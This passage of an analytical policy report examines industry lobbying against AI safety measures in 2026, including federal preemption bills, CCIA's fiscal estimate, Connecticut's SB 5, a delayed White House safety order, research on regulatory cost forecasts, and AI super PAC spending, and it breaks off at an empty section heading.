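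On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework that called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" which states should not regulate. The framework also asked Congress not to override general state laws protecting children, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* notes. The interstate argument has some force, since developers sell the same models nationwide and one large state can in effect set rules for the others, but it is a better argument for a national rule than for no rule.

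A national law needed votes from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to the Institute for Law & AI, she said the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Their draft Great American AI Act, released in June, would have overridden state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the overridden laws could include three state laws on frontier developers. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI safeguards, objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the bill would turn the minimum standards now set by states into a federal maximum.

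### What the FRONTIER Act offered in return

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Section 9(b) would bar states from creating "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

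Unlike the moratorium, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace state duties with federal ones, some of them stricter than any state's. Large developers would need an independent audit every year. The very largest would also need an assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, which addresses CCIA's complaint that nobody licensed AI auditors. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

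The bill's definition of a critical safety incident also includes the theft of a model's weights, even if no one is hurt. California's legislators had removed thefts that hurt no one from SB 53 after industry objected. Preemption could therefore have strengthened one of the measures that industry had weakened in the states.

But if the federal law proved too weak, states could not make up for its weaknesses. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies it covers. If the official set them too high, California could not impose its own audit on the companies left out.

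On 19 November 2026, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that changed section 9(b) to floor preemption. The new version would still replace weaker state laws with a national minimum, but it would not give companies the single rulebook that CCIA wanted. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

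### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, when Congress was considering preemption in the defence bill, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. He expected $39 billion to come from cheaper government contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue. The table shows how he calculated the tax revenue.

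| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Forecast increase in GDP from AI by 2035 | 1.5 per cent |
| The same increase in dollars, in 2035 alone | About $660 billion |
| Federal government's share, at 17.3 per cent | $114 billion in 2035 |
| Total for 2026 to 2035, as the increase grows each year | $561 billion |

The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast in the first row, from the research group Penn Wharton, covers AI's total effect on the economy. Wagener's table credits all of it to preemption, which would be right only if state laws would otherwise eliminate the entire gain. In his text, he claims only that without preemption, adoption would slow and most of the benefits would arrive too late to count in a ten-year budget. Penn Wharton published its forecast in September 2025, after the 131 state laws in CCIA's count had passed.

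Preemption would bring in $56 billion in tax if state laws would otherwise hold back a tenth of the gain, and $5.6 billion if they would hold back a hundredth. Wagener offers no evidence for any particular share. His use of the lowest of four forecasts of AI's benefits does not correct this error, although he presents the result as conservative.

The estimated $39 billion saving on contracts also depends on a guess. Wagener assumes that AI makes its users 15 per cent more productive and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 per cent. He multiplies these to get a 3 per cent saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts. That calculation is correct only if another 20 of every 100 workers start using AI. If adoption instead rose by a fifth from, for illustration, 40 per cent, only eight more of every 100 would start, and the saving would be about $16 billion.

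Six months earlier, in May, the same economist had put the total at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). That estimate included more from contracts ($65 billion) and less from tax ($204 billion) than the November one. The May paper counted each year's extra growth only once, while the November paper carried it over into later years, which is the better method. But both papers attribute all the growth in their forecasts to preemption.

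Neither estimate subtracts the harm that state laws would prevent or gives a separate figure for audits or incident reports. A duty to report a stolen model applies to a handful of developers and seems unlikely to stop an accounting firm from using AI. Wagener's examples of costs, such as adding different features for each state, fit laws on everyday business software much better than they fit this kind of duty. Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce similarly cites a study that predicts 40,000 lost jobs in Colorado, but that study is about a broad law on discrimination by AI systems.

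Wagener suggested that Congress could spend the savings from preemption on a $2,500 cheque for every adult citizen. If those savings were only a tenth of what he predicted, the government would have to find about nine-tenths of the money elsewhere.

### Connecticut's SB 5

While the federal campaign continued, the associations also opposed individual state bills. Connecticut's SB 5 covers AI in employment decisions, companion chatbots and frontier models, among other subjects. CCIA opposed it at a committee hearing in March 2026. In April, the Consumer Technology Association sent a letter asking legislators to align the bill with "emerging national standards" (CTA, 2026). The legislature passed the bill on 1 May.

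Two associations then asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, for a veto. NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter on Connecticut SB 5* (2026) argued that the bill would worsen the patchwork just as federal leaders were working on a uniform framework. CCIA's letter, sent the next day, warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment". Both associations could cite a coming national standard, although Congress had not passed one. The prospect of preemption can therefore help block a state measure even if preemption never happens.

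Lamont signed the bill anyway, as his office announced on 29 May. AI Law Wiki's *Connecticut SB 5 AI Regulation 2026* (2026) describes it as the state's third attempt at a broad AI law, much narrower than the earlier ones, and reports that Lamont's office had moved from veto concerns to "qualified support". Employers will have to tell workers and job applicants when they use AI tools in employment decisions, but Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that employers will not have to assess the tools' risks. These notices resemble the cheapest of Australia's abandoned guardrails. The associations failed to stop the final bill, though their opposition may have helped to narrow the earlier ones.

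### The federal safety order that Trump postponed, then signed

On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next day. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, so officials could look for dangerous abilities and repair weaknesses in important computer systems. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licences. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as about as modest a step as the federal government could take.

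Complying would have cost companies little, since they could decline to take part, but there was a commercial risk that a release might be delayed. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, technology companies had pushed for a limit of 14 days instead of 90.

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Several news organisations reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks warned that the voluntary system could become compulsory in practice and that a future president might use it against companies. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* reports that officials disputed both this warning and his claim that even minor updates would need a review.

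The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had also helped persuade Trump. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. A later version of the Post's account, relayed in Enikos' *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, partly supports Musk and Meta. One source said that Trump postponed the order after talking to Sacks and other industry figures, then spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg that afternoon before telling his staff that it could not go ahead. There is therefore good evidence that Sacks influenced Trump, but only weak evidence that Musk and Zuckerberg caused the cancellation.

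O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, reports that Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days after the planned ceremony, although *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* describes it as shelved. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The government would get up to 30 days of early access instead of 90, and officials would have to consult the Commerce Secretary. Industry had won a short delay and a much shorter review, though not the 14 days that some companies wanted.

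### Private calls and public letters

Sacks needed to persuade only one person and could do it in a morning. He did not have to publish his argument or get other companies to agree to it, and some of them disagreed with him. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that OpenAI supported the order before it was cancelled. But a decision that depends on one person can be reversed quickly, and officials who wanted the order soon got most of it back.

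An association works more slowly and usually leaves more evidence. CCIA published its estimate, testified in Connecticut and put its veto request in writing, so others could check and answer its claims. This approach suits a legislature, where no single call can win enough votes. An association also lets its members avoid making requests directly. A technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the large companies all wanted the moratorium but feared that asking for it directly would look greedy. According to the lobbyist, the direct request came from Andreessen Horowitz.

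Working through an association also hides disagreements between its members. Anthropic belonged to TechNet, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

Executives can also use direct access to propose their own measures. Zuckerberg, whose company would be subject to the commitments in the September 2026 White House accord, reportedly suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

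## What regulators know about costs, and who tells them

When an association says that a safety measure costs too much, officials need to know how much it would cost the firms that have to pay for it, and those firms usually know best. In these seven cases, officials seldom had a figure for this cost, and hardly ever one that an independent body had checked.

| Case | Who produced the cost figure | Independent check | What the objection was about | Did the objectors hold the decisive facts? |
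|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | IAPS, for the servers only | No; the Congressional Budget Office costed the government's share, not the exporters' | Both: untested technology, and lost trust in American chips | Yes: how the chips work and what buyers would accept |
| Audits in California and Illinois | Nobody, for developers | Nothing to check | Mostly compliance: no standards or qualified auditors | Partly: they knew their own records, but outsiders could see that auditors were scarce |
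| Incident reports in California and New York | Nobody, for developers | Nothing to check | Mostly compliance: deadlines and paperwork | Yes: how often incidents happen |
| Reports to the Commerce Department | The department | Open to public comment | Mostly compliance, with some fear of losing foreign customers | Partly: cloud providers knew how many accounts they opened |
| EU registration and delay | Commission staff, partly from a survey of 44 companies | In part: the data protection bodies called the projected savings marginal | Compliance | Only on the delay, where companies knew their own costs |
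| Australia's guardrails | Nobody | Nothing to check | Compliance, as a drag on productivity | No: the dispute was over whether existing law was enough |
| Federal preemption | CCIA | None known, though CCIA published its method | Compliance with differing state laws | Partly: firms knew what the differences cost them |

In three of the seven cases, nobody estimated what the measure would cost the firms. The associations' known statements on location checks, audits and incident reports contain no cost figures either. A developer that already paid outside evaluators could have shown legislators what those evaluations cost.

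Illinois adopted its audit without a cost estimate, so the lack of one did not always help the objectors. But an official who wants a compromise and has no estimate cannot tell whether an objection is about a large cost or a small one, and may give up the most important part of a measure to save firms very little. The €100 estimate for EU registration probably helped legislators avoid that mistake.

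### Too much information

Regulators can also lose control of a decision because they receive too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens in American agencies. A court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important comment, so participants have good reason to send everything they have. Wagner blames Congress and the courts for never requiring anyone to filter this information. In a shorter version, Wagner (2011) adds that legal doctrines meant to open up agencies' decisions have had the opposite effect, because only well-informed insiders can follow the result.

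Suppose 40 companies each send an agency 100 pages of technical comments. An official reading 20 pages an hour would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read them once. A charity with one part-time analyst could not keep up, so the companies' claims might go unanswered even if all 4,000 pages were accurate. This is information capture, in which industry gains control over a decision through the volume and complexity of what it submits.

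Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in AI policy. They collected comments from 40 dockets at ten federal agencies. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or request for information. After removing very short comments, duplicates and attachments, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared types of commenter, allowing for comment length and for differences between dockets and organisations.

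The table gives the number of sources cited relative to an individual business writing at the same length. "Unclear" marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Legal sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade or coalition body | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.13 (unclear) |
| Government body | 2.15 | 2.84 (unclear) | 5.57 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 2.20 | 3.39 |
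| University | 2.40 | 1.19 (unclear) | 8.16 |

Universities and civil society organisations cited the most sources overall, though the differences between the last four groups in the table were too small to be sure of. Individual businesses cited far fewer sources, and most of those were websites. If firms were trying to overwhelm agencies with technical literature, one would expect them to cite more sources, and mostly technical ones.

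The associations' preference for legal sources suggests a division of labour in which firms can describe their own experience while their associations argue about definitions, legal authority and overlapping rules. The veto letters in Illinois and Connecticut fit this pattern, as they focused on undefined standards and conflicting laws. Such arguments may be correct, but officials learn little from them about what a measure would cost or whether it would work.

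The study is weaker evidence against information capture than it first appears. It compares comments of equal length, but Wagner was worried partly about length itself, which can overwhelm an agency. Tran and colleagues also left out reports attached to comments, which is how a 300-page consultant's study would usually arrive. And a company's statement about its own costs could decide the matter without citing any source.

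Tran and colleagues also could not measure what the comments achieved, because many of the 40 dockets had not led to a regulation. Other research they cite on federal rules is divided. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but in Alexander Love's analysis of 854 rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Studying public comments also misses private conversations, such as the talks that preceded the changes to SB 53 or the phone call that delayed Trump's order.

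### Too little information

People who work on AI policy have worried more about what companies withhold. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts, including a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers, in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

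Experts described "information management" in nine interviews. They mostly meant withholding facts about AI systems and their development, and information overload came up in only one interview. Their examples of withholding included not disclosing what is in training data and OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer said companies also like to argue about technical details because they know more about them than officials do.

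Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 interviews. It means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. One expert at a technical research organisation said trade associations can do this by presenting a position as the consensus of their industry, to which governments often defer. If that is right, an association may not need to supply a cost figure, because officials will assume that so many firms have good reasons for their position.

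These interviews show what informed people believed, which may differ from what happened. The researchers did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI, and they spoke to the experts before most of the disputes over audits, incident reports and location checks. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Still, the experts' emphasis on withheld facts fits the chip and incident cases better than Wagner's account of excess information does, because officials had no studies of how often thieves steal model weights.

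### When industry's knowledge improves a rule

Officials need to hear from companies. Wei and colleagues call industry participation essential because companies have technical knowledge that governments lack. Comments made the Commerce Department's proposal on cloud customers less burdensome without weakening it, and the chip associations were right about offline data centres.

Older American rules offer similar examples. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) mentions a study of twelve regulations, which found that officials made cost-saving changes to every one during drafting. Some changes came from the agencies' own analysis and others from industry's data or lobbying.

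The water pollution limits that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote for many industries between 1972 and 1978 show what can happen when only one side supplies the details. The affected companies sent most of the comments, including almost all of those about specific costs and limits. Environmental groups wrote less often and in general terms. As the drafts progressed, the agency loosened the limits and raised its cost estimates. Each correction may have been justified, but nobody was looking as hard for errors that would have justified tighter limits or lower cost estimates.

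### How earlier cost forecasts turned out

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) is the best-known comparison of the forecast and actual costs of regulation. It checks regulators' own forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and safety at work. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

For their 1999 working paper, which covered 25 rules, Harrington and colleagues looked for rules with both an agency forecast and a fairly detailed later study, usually by an independent researcher. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's own margin of error or within 25 per cent of its estimate. Few rules had a suitable later study, so the sample is not random.

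Forecasts of the cost per unit, such as per plant or per tonne of pollution, were much more accurate. For rules by the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, these forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high. The difference between total and per-unit costs matters because the total can fall below the forecast when companies don't comply. Suppose a state expects ten developers to pay $5 million each for an audit, or $50 million in all. If five ignore the law, only half the audits happen and the total is $25 million, even though each audit cost what the state expected. Industry similarly spent far less than forecast on OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, mainly because it did not fully comply.

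Harrington and colleagues offer several reasons for the high forecasts:

- Companies found cheaper methods. A year after OSHA limited exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, a new production process was on the market that greatly reduced exposure. The direct costs came to about a quarter of the forecast or less.
- Agencies misjudged how much pollution there was to remove, how many workers a rule would affect, or how many companies would obey it.
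- Officials softened a rule at the last minute and did not update the estimate.
- Agencies estimated the highest likely cost instead of the average, sometimes on purpose, because a low estimate might embarrass them or weaken the rule in court.
- Companies pointed out estimates that were too low, while nobody had the same reason to point out those that were too high.

Regulators also got much of their data from the industries they regulated, directly or through contractors who hired the industries' former employees, so an agency's estimate could contain the industry's errors. A company can make these errors honestly. When asked about a draft rule, it may give the price of equipment already on sale because it does not want to pay engineers to find a cheaper way to comply with a rule that may never take effect.

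Some of this has already happened with AI. The Commerce Department's upper estimate probably counted far too many cloud resellers, and the European Commission used companies' own answers to estimate the cost of missing standards.

### Whether the forecasts were biased

Industry's own forecasts seem to have been worse than the regulators'. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reviews earlier surveys, including Hart Hodges's survey of twelve environmental and workplace rules. Hodges concentrated on industry's estimates. All of them were too high, and eleven were more than double the later cost.

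Simpson doubts that the usual evidence proves regulators' cost forecasts are biased. Most rules may turn out fairly cheap while a few turn out very expensive. If nine rules cost $8 million each and a tenth costs $28 million, the average is $10 million. An agency that forecast $10 million for every rule would be too high in nine cases out of ten, yet its forecasts would add up to the right total. When Simpson tested 18 pairs of forecast and later costs, he could not rule out that the forecasts were right on average, but with so few pairs his test could easily have missed a moderate bias. He thought the forecasts' inaccuracy was a bigger problem than any bias.

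Other surveys also give a less one-sided picture than the first. The White House budget office compared costs for 40 rules in 2005 and found 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 about right, according to Simpson. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* made 34 comparisons from nine new case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The evidence is still thin. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) could draw on 28 peer-reviewed studies, but these covered only 13 EPA rules. The EPA said four case studies of its own were too few to support broad conclusions.

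An official has good reason to doubt a high cost estimate from an industry that opposes a rule, but that doesn't justify cutting every estimate by a fixed percentage. The costs of AI measures may also change differently from those of pollution rules, which often made companies buy equipment that engineers could improve. An audit or an incident report mostly takes skilled people's time, which could become more expensive if many developers need the same few specialists. Location checks are more like pollution equipment, because once someone has written the software, running it on another chip costs little.

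Complying with a rule can also become cheaper over time. In 1986 nobody had a commercial way to make the chemical that later replaced an ozone-destroying gas in most new American car air conditioners. Harrington and colleagues point out that when a delayed rule proves cheap, imposing it immediately might have cost nearly as much as industry had warned. That supports setting a date that gives companies time to prepare, as Illinois did with 2028, rather than waiting without one, because the prospect of a rule often makes companies look for a cheaper method.

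The first Illinois audits will show what audits cost. The state's emergency management agency could collect data on audit fees and staff hours and include it in its annual report. Other states would then have a cost figure that didn't come from a campaign group or a trade association.

### Testing a claim that something cannot be done

"Infeasible" can mean that a method does not exist, that it fails on a large scale or against people who cheat, that it costs too much, or that it would drive customers away. An official should first find out which of these an association means, because each claim requires different evidence.

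The demonstrations on H100 chips showed that location checks are not purely theoretical, but a working prototype may never become practical. When OSHA limited workers' exposure to lead in 1978, it expected smelters to adopt new technology. The technology did not develop as expected, the only American smelter using one of the new processes went bankrupt, and in 1994 lead levels were still above the legal limit. Industry would have been right to say that OSHA was too optimistic.

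A pilot is much better evidence for settling doubts about scale and cost. A regulator could require location checks on a few thousand exported chips for six months and measure how many honestly used chips failed the checks, how many staff hours each false alarm took, and whether hired experts could fake a location. It should decide beforehand what results would be good enough and when the full rule would then start. Otherwise an association can respond to a successful pilot by asking for a larger one.

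A competitor that already complies is evidence that a similar firm can bear the cost. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for SB 315 is similar evidence, though it provides little evidence about small firms, which the law does not cover. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that rivals have to spend as much. Such a company could understate the cost, but its support is still reasonable evidence that the rule is workable, because it has to obey the rule too.

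The objecting firm's own product can be even better evidence than a rival's, because the firm cannot easily dismiss it as different technology. Nvidia's location software narrowed the question to whether location checks could withstand a determined smuggler, which a pilot could answer.

Officials can also ask for sworn statements, since a witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution. This works for facts but not for predictions, because nobody can prove that an association's president lied by calling something "potentially" infeasible. A legislator would learn more by asking a member company's engineers whether they had built a location check, how often it gave the wrong country, and what it cost per chip. Legislators could also have used the answers to check Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances.

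Anyone could confirm that the European standards bodies had missed their deadline, so the Commission did not have to trust the companies that complained about it. Some costs, such as the cost of registration in the EU, are so small that regulators do not need a precise estimate.

Missing facts about costs matter most when a measure would be worthwhile at the lowest plausible cost but not at the highest. If only the objecting firm can supply those facts, the regulator can ask for them in confidence and have an independent engineer or accountant check them. If the firm refuses, the regulator should use its own best estimate, because refusing to give a figure is not evidence that it is high.

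## Who decides, how visibly, and how united the industry is

Neither California nor Illinois had an estimate of developers' costs, so cost estimates cannot explain why California dropped its audit clause and Illinois adopted one. But the politics of the two decisions differed.

Four political conditions might explain when industry wins: the public pays little attention; officials, not an elected assembly, make the decision; one person can change the text late and in private; and the industry is united. The table compares eleven decisions from the seven cases. Its entries on public attention are rough judgements.

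| Measure | Who decided | Could one person change it late and in private? | Public attention | Industry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Governor | He could only veto it | High | Mostly opposed; Elon Musk in favour | Vetoed |
| Audits and early theft reports, SB 53, California | Legislature, after talks with the governor's office | A few people could | Low for these clauses | Associations opposed; Anthropic backed the bill | Audits cut, reports narrowed |
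| Early theft reports, RAISE Act, New York | Governor and legislative leaders | Yes, the governor | High for the bill, low for the clause | Associations and investors opposed | Narrowed |
| Audits, SB 315, Illinois | Legislature and governor | Yes, the governor | Moderate | Split: OpenAI and Anthropic in favour, associations opposed | Adopted |
| Chip location checks | Congress, through the defence bill | Yes, a few negotiators | Low, then high | Associations opposed; Nvidia's position unclear | In the final package, not yet law |
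| Reports to the Commerce Department | Department and president | Yes, the president | Low | Commenters disagreed | Never finished |
| EU registration | Parliament and Council | No | Low | Associations wanted it abolished; no known split | Kept, with a shorter form |
| EU high-risk rules | Parliament and Council | No | Moderate | Many companies wanted a delay | Postponed |
| Australia's guardrails | Ministers | A few people could | Moderate | No known split | Dropped |
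| Moratorium on state AI laws | Senate | No | High | Mostly in favour; Anthropic's head against | Industry lost |
| Voluntary federal safety order | President | Yes, the president | Low until he postponed it | Split: OpenAI in favour | Delayed and weakened |

### Matters the public does not follow

The best-known argument about public attention comes from Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). It compares how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, but voters rarely pay attention to the rules that govern them, so political parties and legislatures largely left organised managers to make those rules.

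Culpepper concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted in Morgan and Ibsen, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*). Salience means how much the public cares about an issue. He explains that politicians gain few votes by learning a technical subject and then fighting managers over it. His evidence covers four countries and mainly one policy area, so it shows how business can win quietly better than it shows how often this happens.

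The clauses on stolen model weights fit his argument well, because few voters could have known that seven added words would delay a report until someone was hurt. But New York's RAISE Act as a whole was popular and well publicised, and the governor still insisted on the narrower clause. Supporters of the theory would probably be right to reply that the public was following the bill and not the clause. Still, the theory becomes hard to test if they can wait for the result before choosing which kind of attention counts.

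SB 1047 counts against the theory more clearly, because companies and public figures argued publicly over the whole bill and the governor still vetoed it. The EU's registration duty is the opposite kind of counterexample, because few voters had heard of it, yet legislators kept it after data protection authorities and campaign groups objected to its removal. A few organised groups may be enough to protect a clause that few voters know about.

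### Elected assemblies and government agencies

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, tested whether business does worse when a parliament has real power. They studied 70 laws the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. In 95 interviews, Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues and the groups that had lobbied on them. This gave 1,043 observations, 651 of them for businesses or their associations.

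For each issue, the officials placed every group's preferred result on a scale from 0 to 100. They also placed the final law and the "reversion point", the result if there had been no agreement. A group's score is its distance from the reversion point minus its distance from the final law. A positive score means the law moved policy towards what the group wanted.

On tyre noise, for example, manufacturers wanted to keep the existing limits (0), which were also the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100), and the final law was at about 75. The manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75.

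The average scores were:

| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| Much conflict between lobby groups | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Little conflict between lobby groups | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Parliament shares the decision with the Council | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Parliament is only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

Business did worse when Parliament shared the decision, even after Dür and colleagues allowed for other differences, such as each group's technical knowledge. The number of newspaper reports made no clear difference. This is only weak evidence against a simple version of Culpepper's argument, because nearly all the proposals had already appeared in at least two of five leading newspapers. The sample therefore provides little evidence about clauses that no newspaper covers.

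The scores measure success, which may be partly due to luck, and do not show that lobbying caused it. They also leave out anything business kept off the agenda before the Commission made a proposal. In a later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen reach the milder conclusion that business is no more influential in the EU than other interests.

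Most of the laws in the research would have added regulation, while the Digital Omnibus reduced it. Without agreement on the Omnibus, the rules for high-risk systems would have started in August 2026, so companies that wanted a delay needed a new law to pass. Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty, as the research would suggest. They also delayed the high-risk rules, which counts against the idea that a strong parliament protects safety rules from industry.

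California's legislature is a clearer counterexample. Its elected members cut the audits from SB 53 after private talks and a closed committee stage.

American agencies seem to give business more of an advantage, at least in their usual procedure. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business comments influenced the content of the final rules, while other comments did not, and business had more influence when it made up a larger share of the commenters. Tran and colleagues note that earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage.

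One reason may be that few others take part. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes research by Wagner, Barnes and Peters on ninety Environmental Protection Agency rules about toxic substances. Regulated firms sent most of the detailed comments and dominated informal meetings with officials.

The Commerce Department's record on AI doesn't fit this pattern well. Its 2024 proposal on cloud customers kept its main requirements after the first round of comments. Its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres took effect before companies could comment. How easily industry can influence an agency can change from one president to the next, or from one month to the next.

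### One person, late and in private

Before a federal agency publishes an important rule, the White House's Office of Management and Budget usually reviews the draft. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the text, and change was more likely when only business groups lobbied. They found no similar effect when only public interest groups lobbied, but this happened in only a handful of cases (The Regulatory Review, *OIRA’s Impact on Rulemaking*, 2020). The amount of rewriting also does not show whether a rule became stricter or weaker.

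New York's "chapter amendments" gave Governor Hochul a similar opportunity, and she used it to replace most of the bill the legislature had passed. President Trump postponed his own safety order after a phone call on the morning of the ceremony. In both cases, people who wanted a weaker text needed to persuade only one person.

But Governor Pritzker had much the same opportunity in Illinois, and he kept the audit clause when NetChoice asked him to remove it. Governor Lamont signed Connecticut's SB 5 despite two requests for a veto. Senator Tim Scott could have kept the Chip Security Act out of the defence package but let it in. In the EU, two large institutions agreed to the delay after months of public debate, so it did not depend on any single powerful person.

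A measure is easier to block when the last stage of the decision is private, but the result still depends on what the person in charge wants. Researchers can compare the texts from before and after that stage, but they often cannot find out who asked for the change.

### Divisions within the industry

Dür and colleagues found that business did worse than citizen groups both on issues where businesses disagreed and on issues where they agreed, although many people expect a united industry to win.

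Some of the AI cases also count against the idea that a united industry gets its way. Most of the industry groups that took a position wanted the moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The EU's registration duty survived, and no known split among companies helped to save it. Measures did not always succeed when companies were divided, either. Musk supported SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it, and OpenAI supported the federal safety order that Trump postponed.

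Illinois is the best case for thinking that division matters, because two of the companies that would have to pay for audits supported them.

In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) describes similar divisions among British banks after the financial crisis. Once the government had made clear that it would impose structural reforms on the largest banks, each bank worried more about its own problems than about shared ones. He expects individual companies to matter more in politics as associations lose their unity. He also describes how united Swiss business associations helped defeat a proposed inheritance tax in a popular vote by presenting it as a threat to small firms. Yet Swiss business was also united when it lost votes on immigration and executive pay.

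### Money for elections

Trade associations can lobby sitting legislators, while super PACs try to influence who gets elected. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Sherrod Brown, a senator who favoured stricter rules for the industry.

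The table shows the reported figures for the three largest efforts. The figures are not fully comparable because some count money given and others count money spent.

| Fund | Main backers | What it wants | Reported money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million spent on the 2026 elections |
| Two super PACs funded by Meta | Meta | Candidates friendly to technology companies, mostly in California | $65 million given |
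| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other safety advocates | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million spent on the 2026 elections |

The first and last rows come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Meta's total comes from San Francisco Public Press, which cites Politico. On these figures, Public First outspent Leading the Future. Public First also has backers with a commercial interest in AI, so this was partly a contest between AI companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on the condition that the money not go towards elections.

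Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

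Industry money often failed in close races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that involved cryptocurrency or AI super PACs and had a result by 4 November. The super PACs' side lost nine of them. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in strongly Republican South Carolina. Brown, whom Fairshake had helped to defeat in 2024, won a Senate seat in Ohio.

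### The defeat of Alex Bores

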